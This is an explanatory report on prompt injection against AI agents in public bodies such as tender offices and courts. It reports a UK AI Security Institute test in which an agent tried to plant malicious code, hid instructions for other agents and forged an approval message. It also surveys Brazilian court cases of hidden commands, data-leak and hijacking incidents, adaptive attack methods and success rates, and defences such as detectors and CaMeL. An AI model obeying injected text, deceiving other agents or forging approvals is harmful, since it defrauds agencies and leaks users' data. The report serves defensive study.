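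A public body also has more ranks of instruction than these models are usually trained on. A tender may involve a statute, a ministry's guidance, the city's own rules, an official's request and the bid. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between many ranks, and the best gave the right answer in 42.7% of cases. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks, but the later GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% on the many-rank test. These failures came from complicated instructions rather than attacks, but an attacker could exploit them.

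The ranking also makes the labels more useful to an attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once software gives text a privileged label, training makes the model give that text more influence. This training helps the city when the tender software labels a bid as tool output, but if an official pastes a paragraph of the bid into the chat window, the model receives it as the official's own message and ranks it higher.

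### A separate channel for data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model so that the same word has one vector in an instruction and another in data. It divides each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding software selects which tokens to rotate before the model processes them, so a bidder can't turn data into instructions by imitating a marker or claiming to be an official.

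After ordinary training without examples of attacks, the modified models had separation scores 12 to 44 percentage points higher than standard ones. They were also generally harder to attack through documents, though on one test the attacks' average success rate fell only from 45% to 36%. When the researchers used the instruction vectors for the injected text instead of the data vectors, the model followed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the separate vectors caused the improvement.

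A simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of the modified model. Information about where the text came from was therefore available to the model, but it still followed some of the injected instructions. The comparison with the processor fails here because the hardware blocks execution of the marked memory, while a language model only receives the mark as another input to its prediction.

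The experiments tested only single exchanges, with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. An agent works in many steps, and the boundary becomes less clear with each one. For example, an agent might write notes on a bid and later use them to draft the award. The notes are its own text but may repeat a command from the bidder.

Pant and colleagues go further than David C and claim to prove that a complete cure is impossible in standard models. Part of their proof concerns the smallest possible error in telling trusted from untrusted text, when each is equally likely:

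smallest error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. For single words the overlap is obvious, because the city and the bidder both use words like "the". But models process words in context, where the paper assumes the overlap without proving it.

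Another part of the proof is more convincing. Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways, so no amount of training can guarantee that the model will treat every phrasing alike. This supports David C's conclusion about guarantees, though it doesn't rule out models that fail very rarely. Willison has found that recent models are much harder to inject, but he still advises against using one where an attack could do irreversible damage.

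The proof does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which an ordinary program outside the model decides which actions to allow. Such a program could stop the tender office's agent from entering a contract in the register before an official has signed. It would do little to protect the quality score, because the model has to read the bid to judge it, and the program cannot tell whether a score of 32 came from B's maintenance plan or from a sentence hidden in that plan.

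## Where hostile text enters and what it has achieved

The tender office's model reads bids, but a government AI agent may also read email, search the web and keep notes between cases. Outsiders can get hostile text into all of these. A system that follows such text may change a judgement (for example, by giving a higher score), leak information or take an unauthorised action, such as making a payment.

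Hostile text can change a system's judgement even if the system has no tools or channel to the outside, because its ordinary function is to produce judgements. A model that only scores bids, with no access to email or the procurement register, is therefore still exposed, as are systems that assess benefit claims, visa applicants or candidates for public jobs. A leak, by contrast, requires some channel to the outside, and an unauthorised action requires a tool.

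### Entry points

| Entry point | Who can write there | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted documents and images | Anyone entitled to file a bid, claim or petition | Extracts the text and passes it to the model |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Reads the message in order to sort, summarise or answer it |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | Fetches the page to check a fact and reads everything on it |
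| Tool results | The tool's supplier, anyone who breaks into the tool, and the authors of the records it returns | Adds the result to the model's text before the next step |
| Stored memory | The agent, which may copy from earlier documents, and anyone who can add to its files | Loads the notes or files again in later cases |
| Messages from other agents | Another agent, or someone who imitates it | Often accepts the message without checking it |

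Hidden text in documents works because software can read text that people can't see. A PDF stores each character along with its colour, size and position. White letters on a white page are invisible on screen, but software that extracts the text usually keeps the letters and drops the colour. CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), a technical note by the council that oversees Brazil's courts, says text can also be hidden in file metadata, comments, invisible layers and images that software converts into text. Attackers don't always need to hide their instructions. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, warns of instructions in image captions, bibliographies and the last pages of long documents. An official could see these but may never read that far.

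Tools carry a similar risk, since their results go straight into the text that the model reads. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, points out that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. Attackers can publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of legitimate tools, and agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A legitimate tool can also return hostile text. If a company writes an instruction into its entry in a business register, a search of the register will return that instruction to the model.

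An attack hidden in stored text can outlast the case in which it arrived. In July 2026, Willison described a laboratory demonstration by Håkon Måløy against Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot alter the new document and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used the new document as a source could spread them further, even without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but at that point no fix covered the whole class of attack. In a tender office, one infected bid could contaminate an award letter and then the next letter that an official drafts from it.

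In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI models internet access while testing their hacking skills. One agent mistook an outside software project for part of its task and tried to get malicious code into it. According to Willison, it hid an instruction for other coding agents in a bug report and left the next agent a fake message saying the code had already been approved. The institute says the attempts failed. An attacker could send a similar forged approval to an agent that pays invoices once another agent has cleared them.

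### Hidden commands in Brazilian court filings

Brazil's courts have documented a series of attempts to manipulate the output of their AI tools. The courts use language models to summarise files, sort cases and prepare drafts. A national rule requires human review and prohibits fully automated rulings, so these tools have at most practical authority.

In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, found instructions in a petition, written in white text on a white background, for any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Marques's *Prompt injection* reports that the discovery involved Galileu, a tool that helps labour courts draft rulings. The judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 ($16,000 according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*).

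The Pará text may have been meant for an AI tool used by the other side's lawyer rather than for the court, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso, notes that the text could have affected the defendant, the defendant's lawyer or the court. The two lawyers said they wanted to protect their client from AI.

The São Paulo state court found a more direct attempt in the same month. Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026) describes a petition against a bank containing instructions for any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief. The lawyer had filed it in 2025, and the text was in the court's files for more than four months before anyone noticed. His firm said it was investigating where the text came from because many people help write its petitions.

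Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026) reports that the court found such commands in standardised petitions that one lawyer had filed in two cities. A judge rejected the claims in one decision and fined the lawyer ten times the monthly minimum wage.

In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, a lawyer hid a command on all 20 pages of an appeal, telling a chatbot to summarise in favour of his client and against a bank. The bank's law firm found the command and told the judge, who fined the lawyer R$8,100. Correio Braziliense quotes his explanation that the text was an accidental "technical residue".

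By September the practice had reached the highest courts. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) reports that the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) fined a municipality 10% of the value of the case after its lawyer signed an appeal containing a hidden command. The article also promotes a company's detector for such commands.

A lawyer at the Supreme Court admitted hiding text that told AI tools to grant his appeal, saying he acted out of "anguish". *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that the justice in charge, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI for his votes. If so, the hidden text could not have influenced them. Days later, another justice fined a lawyer R$5,000 for prompt injection (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*). According to Estado de Minas, the injected text in that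 case told the AI to refuse all commands, which would have made the tool useless rather than biased. A security module in the court's AI platform detected it.

These were real attacks on tools that public authorities use. Judges mostly punished them as bad-faith litigation, though several also notified prosecutors. Viegas (2026) notes in *Prompt injection e os limites éticos do uso da IA* that Brazil has no specific offence of prompt injection, but that existing crimes such as procedural fraud may apply.

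No report on the Brazilian cases identifies a ruling that a hidden command changed. This is limited reassurance, because the known cases are the ones that somebody detected. A tool that flags a hidden command has usually not followed it blindly, while a tool that follows one may leave no trace in its output except a summary that omits the other side's best argument. CNJ warns that such a summary can look impartial. The cases show that people try this and that courts catch some of them, but we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

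The courts have started to look for hidden text systematically. STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026) records that the court was already using its new AI computers to analyse filings for prompt injection in August. CNJ advises courts to keep information about font size, colour and position, separate suspicious text from visible text before the model reads the file, and store the suspicious part as evidence. That should catch white letters on a white page, but not an instruction in normal type on page 58. CIJMG suggests that judges add a warning to their prompts and ask the model to report whether it followed any hidden command, though the report would come from the same model that the command may have manipulated.

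Criminals have also tried to influence AI systems' judgement outside government. Proofpoint, a security company, cites a case from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* in which a scam page contained instructions meant to make AI ad reviewers approve it. This is close to what a dishonest bidder would do, since the AI system only had to judge a submission.

### Leaked information

Several companies have had to repair assistants that could leak what they read. In January 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a hostile message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to a form the attacker controlled. The assistant could display images from certain websites, so it could send the data in the address of an image request, without sending an email. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

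Ayush Paul got around a defence meant to stop Anthropic's chatbot Claude from leaking private information through the web addresses it opens. Claude could open only addresses that the user or a search had supplied, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site full of links and led Claude to reveal information through which ones it opened. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's stored memories. Willison reported in July that Anthropic had removed Claude's ability to follow links on the pages it fetches.

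Willison also describes a demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in which the agent needed approval to send messages anywhere except the user's own inbox. A message sent there could contain an image, and opening it could pass download links for the user's files to the attacker. In a tender office, an agent with no permission to write to bidders could leak rivals' sealed prices in the same way.

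### Unauthorised actions

Manus is an AI agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that in 2026, researchers at the security company Salt Labs sent it emails with hidden instructions. At first Manus recognised the instructions as malicious and warned the user. The researchers then disguised a harmless test program in an unusual encoding, and Manus decoded it and ran it on its server before issuing the warning. If a government agency's agent made a payment this way, the warning would come too late to stop it. Salt Labs reported the flaw, and the attack no longer works.

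Attackers went further against Cline, an AI coding tool that Willison wrote about in March 2026. Cline used an agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit, and the software put each report's title into the agent's prompt. A hostile title could make the agent run an outsider's program. The agent did not have the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a temporary file store with the program that did. An attacker could plant files there to reach the publishing program and steal its passwords.

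A researcher had warned Cline, but the company didn't deal with the report promptly. An anonymous attacker then published an altered version of the tool, which Cline later withdrew. The altered version only installed another AI assistant on users' computers, but it could have done much worse. The attack began with an agent that sorted bug reports, and a city could easily treat a similar agent as too minor to need much protection.

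### Criminal tools

In July 2026, Proofpoint reported that criminals had also begun advertising prompt injection tools and services, some by subscription (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Proofpoint says the tools are still experimental, and an advertisement on a criminal forum is poor evidence that a product works.

Hostile text on the open web is becoming more common but remains fairly crude. Google found 32% more malicious cases in its February 2026 scan of a public web archive than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild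 Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys among the aims of the texts that Forcepoint collected. An instruction to make a payment is harmless to a model that can only summarise, so attackers who write one presumably expect some agents to be able to make payments.

### The procurement-agent scenario

The six agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, includes a hypothetical scenario about government-style purchasing. An organisation has an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the first agent's output and stop checking it.

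The attacker breaks into a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, rather than submitting a bid. Nobody considered the tool a serious risk, but through it the attacker can use the agent's access rights to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off because the agent has permission to carry out each request. The agencies call this a confused deputy. They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out such a deployment.

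The logs look legitimate because they accurately record what the agent did. Suppose the city's register shows that at 14:02 the procurement agent changed the bank account on the street-light contract. The agent did make that change and had permission to make it. The entry would be identical whether an official or hostile text had prompted the change. Security software that looks for strange users or failed logins would find neither. An investigator needs to know what led the agent to make the change, which the log doesn't record.

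To find out, the city would have to store everything the agent read before each action, including tool responses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, but they warn that such logs become very large and repetitive. A hostile bid stays on file, but a hostile tool response may be lost once the agent has read it unless the city saves it.

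## How often attacks succeed against trained and filtered models

Researchers measure how often prompt injection works by attacking models in tests where they can count every attempt, which isn't possible with Brazil's court cases. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%. They vary widely even for a single model, largely because researchers count different things.

### What a success rate counts

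The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, such as making an agent send a file to a stranger. Researchers have to decide what counts as reaching the goal and what to divide by.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest from late 2025 in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, for a success rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to harms such as a city losing money, which can happen even when the agent doesn't conceal the action.

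Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts. But participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (35%). Anyone could enter the contest, so the 0.5% includes many weak attempts.

The table lists these figures with other results for the same model. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, also has a benchmark of particularly strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results. Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent against a program that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each environment.

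| What the testers counted | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the public contest | 0.5% |
| Contest scenarios in which at least one attempt worked | 35% |
| Contest attacks that had worked on at least one model, tried again | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Adaptive attacks on the browser agent, no added safeguards | 8.0% |
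| The same attacks with Anthropic's improved safeguards | 1.4% |

A supplier could truthfully quote an attack success rate of either 0.5% or 63% for this model. A public body comparing offers needs to know who attacked the model, how many attempts they had and which safeguards were on.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

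1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If they were, the 4.7% success rate for one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 would rise to 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that trying each of five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%.

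One reason is that an average hides differences between scenarios. Suppose half of all scenarios resist every attack, and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average for one attempt is 1%, as before. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 43% overall instead of 63%.

Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so p rises with successive attempts. Sending the same text again helps less, and hardly at all if the software always picks the most likely token.

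A bidder normally gets one attempt at prompt injection per tender, while someone who files benefit claims under many names may get thousands. But the bidder can first test many versions in private on a similar model and submit only the text that worked there.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A test with fixed attacks reuses existing hostile texts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence and revises the text until it gets through.

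CAISI tested existing and new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich in which an agent does office tasks, such as handling email, and encounters hostile instructions in the data. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. The new attacks also worked in three other AgentDojo environments, so an attacker may not need to know an agency's system in detail.

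Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this for 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their main attack on agents was an automated search. One language model proposed hostile texts, the software tried them on the defended agent, and another model scored how close each one came to succeeding. The first model then used the best attempts and the feedback to write new ones, with a limit of 800 attempts per scenario. The researchers also trained an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that worked, and held a contest with more than 500 participants.

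The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. The search and the contestants both attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, the contestants together succeeded in all of them, and the best contestant among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. These figures describe what a determined attacker eventually achieves, often with a lot of help. For example, the search could see a detector's confidence score, which an agency would not normally show a bidder.

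The largest of these contests took place in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every kind of scenario.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Having staff type hostile messages into an agency's chatbot may therefore reveal little about the danger from submitted documents.

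The researchers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attempt broke a model in 20–60% of scenarios. After ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defences change only the model's input. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each part. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the tender office's model would receive "score this bid" both before and after the bid. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting and a detector called Prompt Shields among Microsoft's protections.

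These methods assume that hostile text distracts the model from the user's task. Nasr and colleagues' search got around them by presenting the hostile action as a step the model had to complete before the task. Reminding the model of the task doesn't help then, because the hostile action appears to be part of it.

The search succeeded against an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100% of scenarios without a defence, 99% with spotlighting and 95% with sandwiching. It typically needed 13 or 14 attempts in each case. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such defences don't make a model more robust, but their results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini are less clear, because spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger search would break this model as well, but they haven't shown it.

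### Training models to resist

Developers can instead train the model, for example to follow an instruction hierarchy, but an attacker can imitate a higher-ranking source. Zou and colleagues found that in the spring 2025 contest, text disguised as a new system prompt worked on every model and in every kind of scenario.

A similar attack from the late 2025 contest needed only small changes between uses. It combined a claim that the model was in a simulation with a fake control panel, and it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, since the attack worked on models from several companies.

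Some models have nevertheless become harder to attack. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, which comes from the company that proposed the hierarchy. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, but it typically took 58 attempts, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hierarchy may explain part of the difference, though the two models differ in many other ways.

The other method is adversarial training, in which developers show the model many attacks and train it to carry on with the real task. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained this way. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against the ordinary Llama and 5% against SecAlign, but the adaptive search succeeded 100% of the time against Llama and 96% against SecAlign. The training did make the attacker work harder, raising the typical number of attempts from 14 to 37.

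SecAlign had learned to resist the attacks in its training data, and the search found others that worked. According to Nasr and colleagues, research on image recognition suggests a better approach, in which an attacker keeps generating new attacks while the model trains. But the model becomes robust only to the kinds of attack that the attacker can generate. Guo and colleagues trained a model in roughly this way, and it still failed at times.

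### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate model that classifies a document as safe or hostile before the main model acts on it. The agency can add one without changing the main model. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of them and in 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes, with no obvious attempt to override anything, so a detector could hardly flag them without also flagging real notes.

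Stricter detectors interfere with ordinary work. The agent completed 74% of its normal tasks without a detector but only 39% with PIGuard. With another detector, PromptGuard, it completed 72%, but the search still succeeded in 94% of scenarios.

A more elaborate detector called MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the material probably caused it, because the user's request was different. An attacker who knows this can write a text that takes effect only when the real request is present. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search for attack texts succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON worked and in 95% with it.

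MELON still stopped most individual attempts. In one contest scenario, it reduced the success rate of attacks on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4% per submission. That may be enough against a bidder with one chance and no way to test attacks beforehand, but not against someone who can run an automated search.

Even an accurate detector has trouble when hostile documents are rare. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 documents, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

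Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9

The detector raises about 1,010 alarms, and about 10 of them are real. If staff spend five minutes on each, they need 84 hours to find those 10 documents. They may also stop looking carefully after the first few hundred false alarms. If the software rejects flagged documents automatically, it turns away about 1,000 honest submissions.

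For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The agency can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks. The 99% detection rate is also optimistic, because it holds only for attacks like those in the detector's test. An attacker who adapts can push it far lower, while the false alarm rate stays the same.

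Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop crude attacks. The security module at Brazil's Supreme Court caught one such attack.

### Results from 2026

AI developers publish many of their test results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes two tests worth comparing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for the first, a new benchmark based on indirect injections. In the second, professional attackers targeted a browser agent in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. VentureBeat describes this test in its report on the earlier Opus 4.8.

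| Model | Benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Browser agent, no added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | no figure |

Anthropic's models rank differently on the two tests. Sonnet 5 does worst of the four on the benchmark but best as a browser agent, while Mythos 5 resists the benchmark's attacks well but often fails in the browser. An agency can't infer from one kind of test how a model will do on another.

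The benchmark comparison between companies also needs some caution. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, and that it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A set of existing attacks allows a fair comparison at the time of testing, but is a weaker test of how models resist an attacker who adapts. After the late 2025 contest, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, so later models may have been trained on similar material.

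The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios when the agent ran with the safeguards in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, up to about 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also search for the vulnerable situations, so they could succeed more often than that.

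An earlier system card shows that attack success depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%, VentureBeat reports. In coding tests of the later Opus 4.8, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards. The coding tests or the attackers may have differed, so these results don't necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 is weaker than Opus 4.6.

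Older figures from outside the developers show the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues took about 2,700 attacks that had succeeded in a contest and tried them on other models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks that had worked on the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, were the most successful on other models. These 44 attacks succeeded 44–81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on the weak Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agency uses would therefore benefit more from testing attacks on a strong model than on a weak one.

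CAISI, which worked on the analysis, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that its separate tests found the Chinese DeepSeek models easier to hijack than leading American ones. But in the contest, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model.

The best models have clearly improved, but progress is uneven. OpenAI's result on the benchmark hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater general ability doesn't reliably make a model harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack, and the correlation could easily be due to chance.

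Attacks that rarely succeed can still be profitable when attempts are cheap. In the earlier example of benefit fraud, the attacker submits 1,000 claims for €3,000 each, at a total cost of €2,000. If the claims succeeded at the 0.2% rate recorded for single attempts against Opus 5, the attacker would expect two successes and a gain of €4,000 before any penalty.

Newer tests more closely resemble real use. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its contest several times up to August 2026 and has since opened a three-week public competition to attack agents as companies deploy them. Reflection, a co-sponsor, calls the competition the largest and most realistic of its kind.

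### How closely the tests resemble official work

In some ways, the contests make attacks easier than they would be against an agency. Dziemian and colleagues let participants read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and told them exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A bidder for an agency's contract knows the published criteria but not the agent's system prompt or the names of its tools.

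In other ways, contest conditions make attacks harder. Each attempt in the late 2025 contest had to work in a single turn, whereas a real agent may come back to the same file for weeks. The prizes totalled $40,000, so few participants would have spent months on one scenario, but a firm that wants a €2 million contract could afford to.

The most important difference is what the tests count as success. Most scenarios in the late 2025 contest involve online shopping, health care, finance, software development and similar work, and some use simulated approval workflows, which are fairly close to the work of an office. A program checks whether the agent took a forbidden action. But a bidder who wants two more points for quality doesn't need the model to do anything forbidden, because the model is supposed to award points.

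Nasr and colleagues came closer to this with a detector called Data Sentinel. It gives a model a suspicious document and a secret word to repeat, and treats the document as hostile if the model fails to repeat the word. The researchers tried to make the main model classify texts by the attacker's criteria instead of the user's without triggering the detector. They evaded the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The successful text redefined the categories in the task and contained no command that looked obviously out of place. A bid could do something similar by explaining what "quality" ought to mean.

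A tender office could run its own test with old bids. The model would score each bid unchanged, then score it again with hostile or merely flattering text added. Because a model's scores can vary between runs, the office would need to score both versions many times and compare the averages. In the street-light tender, an average rise of two points would change the winner, but a test that counts only forbidden actions would record a success rate of zero.

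## Limiting what a manipulated system can do

Training and filters make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but a determined attacker can still get through. Many security researchers therefore assume that a hostile document will sometimes fool the model, and they limit the damage with ordinary code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers should harden the whole system and accept that individual parts, including the model, are unreliable.

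According to David C, a manipulated agent can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to its tools. To judge the danger, a city can go through its tender agent's tools and ask which it would hand to a dishonest bidder.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that runs tenders should not be able to open the payroll, because it has no use for it. This helps, but the agent's legitimate task still includes things a bidder must never do, such as entering a contract in the procurement register.

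David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's level. The rule resembles the Biba integrity model of 1977, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data becomes as untrustworthy as the data and may no longer change anything more trustworthy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* applies the Biba model to agents.

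In the tender office, Firm B may read the published criteria and upload its own bid. The model that reads B's bid should therefore receive only the criteria and that bid, with no access to rival bids, email or the register, and no way to save notes that a later case will load. The software starts a fresh copy of the model for each bid. An ordinary program checks the official's signature and then makes the entry in the register.

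If the model that reads Firm B's bid has no access to Firm A's sealed price, text hidden in the bid can't make the model leak that price. This holds however well Firm B words the attack, because the protection doesn't depend on detecting it.

Strictly applied, though, the rule would prevent a city from using a model to score bids. Once the model has read B's bid, its score carries no more weight than B's own opinion of the bid, and bidders have no right to award themselves points. A city that uses the score anyway makes an exception to the rule where a bidder has the most to gain from manipulating the model.

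### How CaMeL works

Many useful tasks require an agent to read outsiders' text and then act on what it finds. In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design for such tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts, which are two language models and an ordinary program called the interpreter.

Suppose an official asks the agent to pay Firm B's May invoice, and a criminal has tampered with the invoice.

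1. **Plan.** One model, the planner, receives the official's request and a description of the tools, but never sees the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the invoice, find the amount and the account number, make the payment.
2. **Read.** The interpreter runs the program. To find the amount and the account number, it calls the other model, the reader, which has no tools and returns only those two values. If the invoice contains a command to email rivals' prices to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends email and the reader cannot add one.
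3. **Track.** The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The account number carries the tag "from the invoice", and so does any value calculated from it.
4. **Check.** Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. The policy is a few lines of code. The city's policy could refuse to pay any account number that came from an outside document and accept only numbers from its own supplier register.

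The first two steps give what researchers call control-flow integrity, meaning outsiders' text cannot add steps to the plan. That would not stop the criminal here, who only wants to change the account number in a payment the official requested. The tags and the policy stop this attack, but only if someone at the city has anticipated it and written the policy.

### Security and usefulness

*Adaptive Evaluation* reports CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, the test environment with simulated office tasks. Under attack, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for the same model without it. No attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded against it. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

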